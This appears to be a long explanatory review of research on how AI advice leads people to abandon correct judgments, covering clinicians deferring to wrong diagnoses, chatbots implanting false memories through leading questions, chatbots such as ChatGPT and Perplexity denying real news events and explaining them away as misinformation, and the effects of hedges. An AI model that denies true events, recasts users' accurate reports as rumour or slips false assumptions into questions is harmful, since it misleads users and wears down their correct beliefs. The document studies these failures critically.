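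These averages include the three patients for whom both groups received sound recommendations. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three would have been about twice the average, at 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis.

As in the mammography experiment, though, the trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so the gap doesn't show how many correct diagnoses the physicians gave up. A third group without ChatGPT would have provided a baseline. A group without the course would have shown how much the training helped, but without one, the trial shows only that physicians could still be misled after 20 hours of training.

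Warnings may not stop clinicians from following incorrect AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians did so even after being told that the system was unreliable. Dratsch has suggested other safeguards that his experiment did not test, including showing the system's confidence in each output and making sure doctors feel accountable for their own decisions.

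### Keeping a diagnosis but doubting it

Most of these results are about which answer doctors gave, but a doctor can also keep an answer and become more or less confident in it, and the reasons may differ. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. Those who changed a category gave various reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment, so their confidence could shift without a second look at the image.

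In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 members of the general public read eight short descriptions of patients' symptoms. For each one, participants picked the most likely of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). They then heard a voice recommend a diagnosis, with two or three sentences of reasons, before choosing a diagnosis and rating their confidence again. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance so that half would agree with the participant's choice and half would contradict it.

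When the voice agreed, participants changed their diagnosis in 4 of 324 trials (1.2%). When it disagreed, they changed in 148 of 324 (45.7%).

Participants' average confidence fell only slightly after the AI contradicted them, from 4.42 to 4.34, because two opposite changes partly offset each other. In the 176 trials in which participants kept their diagnosis, their confidence fell by 0.36 points. In the 148 trials in which they switched, they were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

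People who drop their diagnosis after hearing an objection can feel surer than before, but their new confidence refers to a different diagnosis. Even a perfectly rational person's confidence need not fall much after a switch. Suppose she is considering three diagnoses and is 60% sure of one and 20% sure of each of the others. An adviser that is right 70% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to name either wrong option, recommends one of the others. By Bayes' theorem, she should switch and be 54% sure of the new diagnosis. If the adviser had agreed with her, she should have become 88% sure of her original diagnosis.

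Agreement raised participants' confidence by 0.96 points, far more than disagreement lowered it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports what one already believes. The example shows that some of the difference could arise without bias, but it doesn't explain why participants who kept their diagnosis lost so little confidence. A rational person who is contradicted but not persuaded should often lose a good deal of it, though those participants may also have been the ones who trusted the AI least.

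The experiment can't show how many correct diagnoses people abandoned. The researchers built each description from the symptoms listed for one disease in an artificially generated dataset, so each question had an intended answer. But they are not medical professionals, no clinician validated the cases, and they did not score any option as correct. Some of the 148 switches may have been improvements. The experiment shows only that the voice contradicted people whether or not they were right, and that they changed their answers nearly half the time.

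The participants were mostly under 35, and the researchers recruited many of them through their own networks. They were judging strangers' symptoms. People might defend a diagnosis of their own pain more stubbornly, because they can feel the pain and the AI can't, or they might be too worried to trust themselves. A warm, human-like voice changed no more minds than a flat, mechanical one, even though participants rated the warm voice as more trustworthy. This result may matter for product design.

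### Why deferring can still help patients

Doctors may still do better with AI than without it, just as a user can gain by deferring to a more accurate assistant. The losses have to be weighed against the mistakes that the AI corrects, and the best evidence on breast screening supports using AI.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other kind, an AI system sent each mammogram to either one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

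Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer. Slightly fewer cancers were found between screenings with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), though that difference could be due to chance. Based on these figures, screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other.

Radiologists could have abandoned some correct readings because of the AI and still produced these results. In both groups, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer got a false alarm. Suppose that, for every 1,000 such women, the AI led radiologists to recall three whom they would otherwise have correctly cleared, and to clear three whom they would otherwise have wrongly recalled. There would still be 15 false alarms, but three women would have had unnecessary tests because of the AI. The trial compares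 totals for the two groups, so it can't show whether this happened. It also doesn't show that radiologists did better by deferring when the AI contradicted them, because some of the benefit may have come from the way the AI divided up the work.

In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and order tests. Park (2026), in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 22% right without reference materials and 36% right with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency-room cases, the system got 80% right and physicians 47%.

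If the physicians with references had replaced all their diagnoses on the hard cases with the system's, they would have gone from 36 correct out of 100 to 83, a net gain of 47. They would have lost a correct diagnosis wherever they were right and the system was wrong, which could have happened in anywhere from 0 to 17 cases, since the system missed 17. If its errors were independent of theirs, they would have lost about 6 correct diagnoses and gained about 53. The net gain is 47 however many they lost, so it is hard to tell from a high overall score how many correct judgments people gave up.

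The gap between the system and the doctors who would use it is probably smaller than the study found. Park relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the physicians in the study were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. A team of specialists would be right more often, so the AI could talk them out of more correct diagnoses and would have fewer errors to correct. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the cases were also simulations and that the results did not establish what would happen to patients.

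### Who bears the loss

When a doctor gives up a correct diagnosis, the patient bears the consequences, whereas a student who gives up a correct answer in an experiment only gets a question wrong herself. The affected patient is usually not the one the AI helped. For example, an AI may find one woman's tumor but lead a radiologist to order tests for another woman after rightly ruling out cancer. The second woman is unlikely to learn that her radiologist was right the first time.

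The losses are probably concentrated among the kinds of patients the AI handles badly, since they can occur only where the AI is wrong and the doctor would have been right. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology AI assistant that improved readers' performance overall but led them to follow incorrect suggestions on hard cases. Patients of inexperienced doctors may also be at greater risk. In both experiments that compared levels of experience, the least experienced readers were the most easily misled, although they may also have the most to gain from an AI that is right.

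Counting correct and incorrect readings also leaves out how much each one matters. A missed cancer is usually much worse than a needless follow-up scan, so a hospital might reasonably accept several extra false alarms to find one more tumor. But it can't make that decision from accuracy figures alone, because the decision is about which patients should bear which risks.

When someone uses a symptom checker at home, the person who gives up the correct diagnosis is also the patient. If a woman rightly suspects appendicitis and an assistant persuades her that she has indigestion, there may be no doctor nearby to catch the mistake. Even if she isn't persuaded, losing a little confidence may make her wait until morning to get help.

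## Conversations that weaken accurate memories

A question about one thing can contain a false assumption about another. People can lose an accurate memory this way without noticing any disagreement, whereas a doctor knows that an AI disagrees with her when it says her diagnosis is wrong.

Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s. In a typical study, participants watch an event, such as a car accident at a stop sign, and later read or hear something that gets a detail wrong, such as a question that mentions "the yield sign". On a memory test afterward, many report having seen a yield sign. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. Elizabeth Loftus, the psychologist best known for this research, says in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory is to slip a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question.

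*Time in mind* gives three possible explanations. The false detail may overwrite the original one. Both may stay in memory, with the false one easier to recall. Or people may remember both but lose track of where the false one came from, and think they saw a yield sign they had only read about. *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* describes the theory behind the third explanation, in which people store some information about the source of each memory and have to work out the source when they remember it.

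Participants may instead remember the stop sign but answer "yield" because they think the researchers expect it. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, tested this by repeating a 1978 experiment online. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than others. In a second version, participants could choose among four answers and bet points on them. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so only part of it seems to come from people giving the answer they think researchers want.

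All of these findings concern details, and implanting a memory of a whole event seems to be much harder. Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* describes a reanalysis of a 2023 study in which researchers tried to convince adults that they had got lost in a shopping mall as children. None of the participants formed a fully false memory.

### A witness interview with leading questions

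Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether a chatbot could produce the misinformation effect. They showed 200 adults a silent security video of an armed robbery at a store, had them play Pac-Man for a few minutes as a distraction, and randomly assigned them to four groups of 50:

- The control group went on to the memory test without an interview.
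- The survey group first answered 25 yes-or-no questions on a form. Five of the questions were misleading.
- The scripted-chatbot group answered the same questions one at a time in a chat with what the researchers called an AI police chatbot.
- The generative-chatbot group did the same, but GPT-4 also commented on their answers.

One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

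In the memory test, participants answered questions about the video on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). The researchers counted a false memory whenever someone answered above 4 for one of the five planted details. Almost all of the participants took the test again a week later. On average, they falsely remembered this share of the planted details:

| Group | Same day | One week later |
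|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% figure is the average share of details that people in the last group falsely remembered (1.82 out of five), not the share of people who had a false memory.

The survey best measures the effect of a false presupposition by itself, and its rate was double the control group's. Asking the same questions in a chat window made no clear difference. GPT-4's comments added about 10 percentage points to the scripted chatbot's rate, but they did more than presuppose false details. When participants accepted a false detail, GPT-4 typically told them they were right and elaborated on it. When they didn't, it could tell them that their answer conflicted with the evidence. One participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo (none did). GPT-4 replied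 that this did not match its records and that a tattoo would have been easy to miss, and the participant later reported having seen one. That reply is closer to open contradiction than to presupposition, and the participant may have deferred to what sounded like police records.

Chan and colleagues did not test anyone's memory before the interview, so they could not calculate an abandonment rate, but the control group gives a minimum estimate. About 89 of every 100 answers in that group were free of a false memory, compared with 64 in the generative-chatbot group, so the chatbot must have turned at least 25 of those 89, or more than a quarter, into false memories. The survey must have done the same to at least 12%. Some of the 89 answers came from people who chose the middle of the scale because they hadn't noticed the detail. Giving such people a false memory also replaced a correct judgment,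 since "I don't know" was the right answer for them.

A week later, the gap in false memories between the generative chatbot group and the control group had narrowed from 26 points to 16. The chatbot group's false memories had lasted, but the control group's had nearly doubled. The memory test itself may have caused that increase, because it asked everyone whether, for example, one of the robbers had a tattoo.

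The researchers also report that the generative chatbot doubled people's confidence in false memories, from about 0.5 to 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 3. This partly reflects the increase in false memories themselves. A false memory scored at least 1, so an average of 0.5 must include zeros for people who had none. Confidence in true memories was about the same in all four groups, so people picked up false details about the robbery without becoming less sure of the rest of what they had seen.

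### Less confidence in what an article said

A second experiment by much the same team did find a difference in confidence in accurate memories. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people in five groups of 36 each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short unrelated task, one group read an honest summary, one read a misleading summary, one discussed the article with an honest chatbot, and one discussed it with a misleading chatbot. The fifth group had no contact with an AI. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, and the misleading one mixed false points with true ones.

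Participants then said whether each of 15 points had appeared in the article and how confident they were. Ten had appeared and five were false. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points of any group and the fewest true ones. An anonymous blog post, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, gives a secondhand figure for their rate of false memories, 2.92 times the control group's. The misleading summary had a smaller effect, which Hedrih says could have been due to chance.

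People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their accurate memories of the article than people in the groups that had honest conversations.

It is less clear how much the misleading chatbot reduced people's confidence. An honest chatbot or summary repeats true points from the article, which probably makes people more confident about those points, so part of the gap may reflect a boost that the misled group didn't get. But the misled group also recognized fewer true points than people who had no contact with an AI, which suggests that the conversation itself did some damage.

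The two experiments may have had different results because of where the false details appeared. The witness interview had five false details, and its generative chatbot confirmed correct answers about other things. In the second experiment, the chatbot included falsehoods in a discussion of the article's main points. A reader who half-noticed that the discussion didn't match the article might sensibly become less sure of everything she remembered from the article. This is a guess, since the experiments also differed in other ways (one used a video and the other a text). For now, the evidence that a misleading conversation weakens accurate memories as well as adding false ones comes mainly from one group of 36 people.

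### How a presupposition avoids a dispute

Suppose a landlord has told a tenant on the phone that he will return her whole deposit. She asks an assistant to help her write to him.

The assistant might tell the tenant that landlords usually deduct something for cleaning, so hers probably promised to return only part of the deposit. She would then know that her memory was in question, and she could think back to the call and reply that he had promised all of it.

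Or the assistant might ask, "Did he say how he would work out the cleaning deduction?" She answers truthfully that he didn't. The assistant drafts an email asking the landlord to confirm the amount, and she sends it.

The second question leads her to try to recall how the landlord would calculate a deduction, when what matters is whether he mentioned one at all. Answering either "yes" or "no" leaves the deduction unchallenged, so to reject it she would have to stop and object to the question. She has little reason to look for a problem, because people normally take for granted only what they believe to be true, and the assistant seems to be helping. To answer, she may also have to imagine the landlord talking about a deduction. If that imagined scene feels familiar a month later, she may mistake it for part of the phone call.

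The tenant never decided that she had been wrong. The students who were talked out of their answers could at least ask how often the model was right and lower their confidence accordingly. The tenant can't do that if she doesn't know that she and the assistant disagree.

The example also shows reframing, which means restating a user's claim as a different or weaker one. She reported a promise to return the whole deposit, but the email is about a promise to return part of it. The misleading chatbot in the 2025 experiment seems to have done something similar. According to the blog post, the chatbot mentioned rumors that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked what the participant thought about balancing security and privacy.

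People's trust in the AI should matter less when they don't notice a disagreement than when they are arguing with it. Chan and colleagues found no sign that people who considered the AI more trustworthy formed more false memories. Their sample was too small to rule out a modest link, but a later experiment had a similar result.

### Newer evidence

Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes that experiment, by researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Washington. They showed 331 people an animated video in which a car turns at a stop sign or a yield sign and hits a pedestrian. One or two days later, participants read a summary of the incident. Those who read an accurate summary recalled key details correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read an inaccurate one. The results did not depend on whether the researchers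 said an AI or a person had written the summary, or on how much participants trusted AI.

Accurate summaries would have reminded people of the right answer, so inaccurate ones probably did less damage than the 39-point gap suggests. The experiment independently confirms that people absorb errors from text they believe an AI wrote. It didn't test whether conversation makes this worse, as it did in the 2025 experiment. A summary may have been enough here because the delay was longer, which gave people a day or more to forget what they saw.

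The same researchers checked how ChatGPT and Gemini summarize videos like these without instructions to mislead. On average, the models left out about half of the central events, and 95% of the summaries didn't mention that the car hit someone. The summaries also contained made-up information, but the most striking fault was omission. Participants had read summaries with altered details, so the experiment doesn't show how the typical faulty summary affects memory.

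People can also lose track of sources when nobody plants an error. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote about them, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they were worse at remembering whether an idea or a text was their own if they had used the chatbot, especially if they had produced one and the chatbot the other. They also tended to be overconfident in their memories. This supports the third explanation of the misinformation effect, though confusing whose idea something was is less serious than misremembering what happened.

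Both chatbot experiments used models that are now old. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't make people more resistant to the mistakes that remain, and a plain survey form was enough to double the rate of false memories. A bigger limitation is that the researchers planted the errors, so the results don't show how often an ordinary assistant assumes something false. The 2025 experiment also tested memory immediately after the conversation. Neither experiment involved anything that mattered to the participants personally, and people may defend a memory of their own phone call better than a memory of a stranger's robbery.

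### Neutral questions and warnings

A chatbot that avoids leading questions can help people remember, but it may leave them less sure of accurate memories than a human interviewer does. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) had 30 people answer a chatbot's simple questions ten minutes after a mock-witness task. In an interview a week later, these people recalled an average of 57 correct details, compared with 38 for people who had given no early account, and a slightly larger share of what they said was accurate. People who had given their early account to a person did about as well. However, the chatbot group had been less confident just after giving that account (2.8 out of 5 against 3.5), although the two groups had recalled similar amounts correctly.

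Neutral questions may also help people judge their own memories. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people to write a statement about a robbery video with GPT-4's help. For about half of them, the researchers told the model to ask open questions ("What color was the vehicle?") and avoid leading ones ("Was the vehicle red?"). Both groups remembered the event equally well, but people who felt they understood it clearly tended to remember more of it only in the open-question group. The study was small, so this result needs to be tested again.

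A warning can sometimes help people reject a false detail even after they have heard it. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, Smołka and Rubínová (2026) found that participants accepted less misinformation on a recognition test if they were warned about it after exposure. Labeling text as AI-written doesn't warn people that anything in it is wrong, which may be why the label gave no protection in the traffic experiment.

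## Chatbots that deny events that happened

When an assistant tells a user that an event she has just read about in the news did not happen, she can hardly miss the disagreement, though she may never notice it when answering a leading question.

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump announced the operation on social media hours later (Fortune, 2026). The magazine WIRED then asked four AI assistants about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and suggested that the "confusion" might come from sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or mistaking sanctions and criminal charges for military action. Perplexity, an AI search engine, replied that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", and that any sensational claims the user had seen "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical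 scenarios". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake.

Similar denials followed the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. CBS News found a dozen posts from the day after his death in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, described him as alive. Perplexity's bot on X called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement about it was fabricated. Perplexity later removed the bot.

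Nobody measured whether users believed any of these answers.

### How an assistant misses the news

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, known as its knowledge cutoff. The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a cutoff of September 2024, more than a year before the raid. WIRED therefore called the wrong answers "expected behavior".

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disagrees. When the center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff alone can't explain the first answer. The center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search.

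Searching takes time and computing power, so assistants don't do it for every question. An automatic system decides whether to search based on the question's wording and context, and companies don't disclose how it works. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it. If such systems treat surprising questions as suspicious, they may fail most often on the news people most want to check.

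The correct answer in the 5 January retest might also reflect a repair for this one story, since Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing about the error and thought OpenAI had already fixed it. But any repair was incomplete. In Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), published the same day, a journalist describes asking four assistants a series of questions. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. ChatGPT drew on news articles for some of its answers, but it presented the capture as speculation and, when asked about international law, called the event fictitious.

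ChatGPT also told the journalist that Trump was not the sitting president. The article gives that model's cutoff as the end of August 2025, seven months after Trump took office, so its training text should have covered his return. A model's knowledge probably becomes patchy before its cutoff, because its training text contains far less about the last few months than about earlier years.

### Explaining away a true report

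An assistant that has not searched could reply that it has no information about recent events. ChatGPT and Perplexity went further and explained how the user might have come to believe something false. This is a form of reframing because it presents a true report as a product of rumor.

If an assistant only denies an event, the user can decide whether to trust the assistant or the newspaper that reported it. The explanation also gives her a reason to distrust the newspaper, or her own reading of it. If she accepts that reason, checking may not help much, because she would expect a popular rumor to produce many headlines. Columbia Journalism Review warns that such answers may persuade users that someone has manipulated them.

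In That Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* reproduces an exchange from April 2026 in which a blogger told ChatGPT that US forces had seized Maduro and listed CNN, Al Jazeera and NPR among the sources. ChatGPT replied that the list might come from a faulty search or spoofed pages. It also argued that such a large event would have left an unmistakable trail and that it could see none, which did not persuade the blogger. That argument works only for someone who has been following the news, because an assistant relying on old training text would see no trail whether or not the event had happened.

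Talk of misinformation was plausible in this case because there was some about the capture. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes forged pictures of the captured president that spread on social media. Someone who had seen only one of those pictures would have believed something true on bad evidence. A careful assistant would have told her that the picture was fake but that the capture had happened.

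### How far a denial should lower confidence

By Bayes' theorem, an assistant's denial should lower a user's confidence that an event happened only if the assistant is more likely to deny false reports than true ones. An assistant that has no data from after its training cutoff and denies every later event is equally likely to deny both, so its denial of such an event should not change the user's confidence.

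Usually, though, the user can't be sure which kind of answer she is getting. Suppose she is 95% sure of something she read this morning. The assistant searches for nine out of ten such questions, and its answer is then right 95% of the time. For the tenth question it doesn't search, and it denies the event regardless of the facts. Her confidence after a denial should depend on what she knows about the search:

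| What she knows | Her confidence should become |
|---|---|
| The assistant searched | 50% |
| The assistant did not search | 95% |
| She can't tell | 74% |

So an assistant that makes it obvious when it hasn't searched could keep its users from needlessly losing confidence. Many users would benefit. According to the Pew Research Center, a third of American adults who get news from chatbots generally find it difficult to determine what is true, while 24% find it easy.

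### What a wrong verdict does to belief

The best evidence on how such mistakes affect belief comes from a much older model. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real headlines about US politics, half of them true. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Some saw a verdict from ChatGPT 3.5 under every headline, and a control group saw only the headlines. The researchers had obtained the verdicts by asking ChatGPT whether each claim was likely to be true. Its answers were:

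| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT correctly labeled 90% of the false headlines as false, but it also called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65%. The researchers suggest that this was partly because the true headlines were more recent and so less likely to be covered in the model's training data, which they call the "breaking news problem". An assistant without a working search had the same problem with Maduro's capture.

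Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who saw its verdicts than in the control group (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 18.7). The verdicts therefore reduced the number of correct beliefs about those headlines by at least an eighth. This is not quite the rate at which people abandoned correct beliefs, because they saw the headline and the verdict together and many may never have formed a correct belief.

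Trusting a "false" verdict was reasonable, since 18 of the 22 headlines that ChatGPT called false were false. But trusting it seems to have harmed the participants without helping them much. The researchers report no clear fall in belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT correctly labeled.

When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, participants' belief in the headline rose by 9.12 points (1.7 to 16.4). A typical "unsure" reply said that the claim was possible but that the model had no information about it, and some readers may have taken this as mild support. ChatGPT was unsure about 15 of the 40 headlines, and 13 of those were true, so in this set an "unsure" verdict was evidence of truth. Participants had no way to know this, and their belief in those 13 headlines did not clearly rise. The 9.12-point rise is based on only two false headlines, so it may not apply to hedged verdicts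 in general.

Overall, people who saw ChatGPT's verdicts were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. In a separate group that saw fact checks written by people, the gap between belief in true headlines and belief in false ones was 18 points wider than in the control group. This doesn't show that readers trust people more than AI, because the human fact checks gave a clear and correct verdict on all 40 headlines, while ChatGPT did so on 21. The data on human fact checks also came from about a year later than the rest.

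Almost all of the benefit from human fact checks came from true headlines, where the share of people who believed them rose by 15.6 points. These readers apparently needed reassurance about true news more than warnings about false news, but ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a review that pools many experiments, finds that people are generally biased toward skepticism when they judge news. The bias was stronger in studies that, like the ChatGPT study, showed headlines with a picture and an opening sentence. A chatbot that wrongly denies an event may therefore reinforce skepticism people already have.

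A newer experiment suggests that a chatbot's mistaken verdicts still affect people when the model is better and can search the web. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, questioned a chatbot about each one, and then rated their trust again. The chatbot used GPT 5.1 with live web search and had either a left-leaning or a right-leaning slant. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. Wrong and inconclusive verdicts also changed people's trust significantly. Because participants rated each headline before the conversation, this experiment comes closer to showing that people changed their minds than the ChatGPT 3.5 experiment, which compared groups.

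### How assistants handle fresh news now

Current assistants answer most questions about the day's news correctly when their search works. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February with 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, and Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also scored above 90%. GPT-5 scored 85%. In a one-day check without answer options, accuracy was about 16 points lower.

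The chatbots' accuracy depended mostly on search. When the researchers switched it off for questions about American and Canadian news, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. More than 70% of all errors occurred because the chatbots found no relevant source or found one with different details. Accuracy was lowest for Hindi, at 79%, partly because the chatbots often relied on English pages that gave different details. Someone who has correctly understood a story in a Hindi newspaper is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer than someone who read the news in English.

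In the audit, chatbots occasionally found evidence and then overrode it with their own reasoning or prior beliefs. This accounted for 8% of errors, or about 1% of all answers. But the audit can't show how often chatbots deny events, because its questions presupposed that the event had happened and asked about a detail.

Suzgun and colleagues also tested for the opposite mistake by adding a false detail to some questions. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the four chatbots at noticing it, accepted it 20% of the time. Training chatbots to challenge users' assumptions more often could reduce these errors, but unless the chatbots also check the news, they will challenge more true assumptions too.

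NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports another favorable result. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and they left them unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. A chatbot is thus more likely to support a person's correct doubts about such a story than to undermine them.

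However, every story in that test was false, so a chatbot that rejected anything surprising would have scored 100%. It would also have denied Maduro's capture. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which found in January that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time, also tested only false claims. ChatGPT 3.5 would have scored well on such a test, since it caught 18 of 20 false headlines.

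A test for denials has to include surprising events that really happened. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a dataset that does something similar by including true claims about events from 2024 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's current events page. If an event happened after the model's training cutoff, a model that sticks to what it learned in training counts as failing.

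*LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake news, finds that leading models still often call a claim ambiguous even when they have enough evidence to call it fake.

In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims its staff were investigating, and found 39 major errors in five months. Most involved accepting fake or mislabeled material as genuine, but Grok also denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, and a Gemini model called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. The Gemini model repeated this error after Full Fact had published an article identifying the footage.

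Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reproduce what ordinary ChatGPT users see. The mix of errors also reflects the claims Full Fact checks. Most are false or misleading, so a chatbot has many chances to accept a fake and few to deny a real event.

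## Hedges and the confidence an assistant expresses

An assistant that can't tell whether an event happened can hedge instead of denying it, for example by starting its answer with "I'm not sure, but". A good hedge makes people less likely to accept a wrong answer but just as likely to accept a right one. When an answer is more reliable than its wording implies, the hedge is unwarranted and can lead people to reject something true.

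### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared the two kinds of hedge using recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person (the Helper) sees a pattern of four blocks and tells an AI (the Worker, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1) which pieces to place. The Worker chooses from 24 pieces that the Helper can't see, many of which look alike. If the Helper asks for the pink spiral piece and there are two, the Worker may place the wrong one and report that the job is done.

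The researchers showed recorded turns to 210 adults in Britain, who judged them from the Helper's side. Participants rated how likely each placement was to be correct and said whether they would accept it, undo it, ask the Worker to explain, or give a clearer instruction. Only about 36% of the placements were correct.

Each participant saw one version of the Worker's messages:

| Version | Correct placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
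|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong placements only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, participants could not tell correct from incorrect at all. A description helped because they could compare it with what the Helper had asked for.

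For the third version, the researchers used the right answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong placements and none of the correct ones. Participants accepted 34% of the hedged placements, compared with 59% among people who saw the same placements with only a description. Acceptance of correct placements fell from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance.

No real assistant can hedge like this, because doing so requires knowing which answers are wrong. The fourth version used a rule that a real system could follow. The researchers had the model estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the estimates were spread over many pieces. This rule hedged 42 placements, 29 of them wrong (69%) and 13 correct. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% on the correct placements and from 57% to 41% on the wrong ones, though the second drop could be due to chance.

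At these rates, the hedges would lead someone who judged all 42 placements to accept about five fewer wrong ones and about five fewer correct ones. Whether that does more harm than good depends on what happens after the person rejects a placement. In a puzzle, asking the Worker to explain takes a few seconds.

Thirteen placements is a very small sample, and the researchers did not test that drop for statistical significance. Acceptance of all correct placements, hedged or not, was 18 points lower than with descriptions alone, and that difference could also be due to chance. Still, there is good reason to expect such hedges to do poorly. About 64% of all the placements were wrong, so hedges added at random would have fallen on wrong ones almost as often as these did. A hedge therefore justified lowering the estimated chance that a placement was correct by only about 5 points, from 36% to 31%,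 but participants' average estimate for the 13 correct placements fell by 23 points.

Across all the recordings, the model's confidence in its placements averaged 55%, close to the 53% it got right. But a model that was 53% confident in every placement would be perfectly calibrated and still have no basis for deciding which ones to hedge. In further tests with three models, vague instructions lowered the models' confidence, as they should. Surrounding the right piece with look-alikes raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely lowered their confidence. The models were often almost as confident in a wrong look-alike as they would have been in the right piece.

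A hedge on a whole answer also leaves readers to work out which part is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants found that marking individual uncertain words gave them an "attention guide" to what to check. Others noticed that the displayed certainty did not always match the quality of the answers.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied hedges in an experiment with 404 people. According to Poelitz and colleagues, hedging made people less confident in the AI's answers and less likely to accept them. Microsoft cites the same work in advising designers that hedges can reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire, so designers should test them with a system's actual users.

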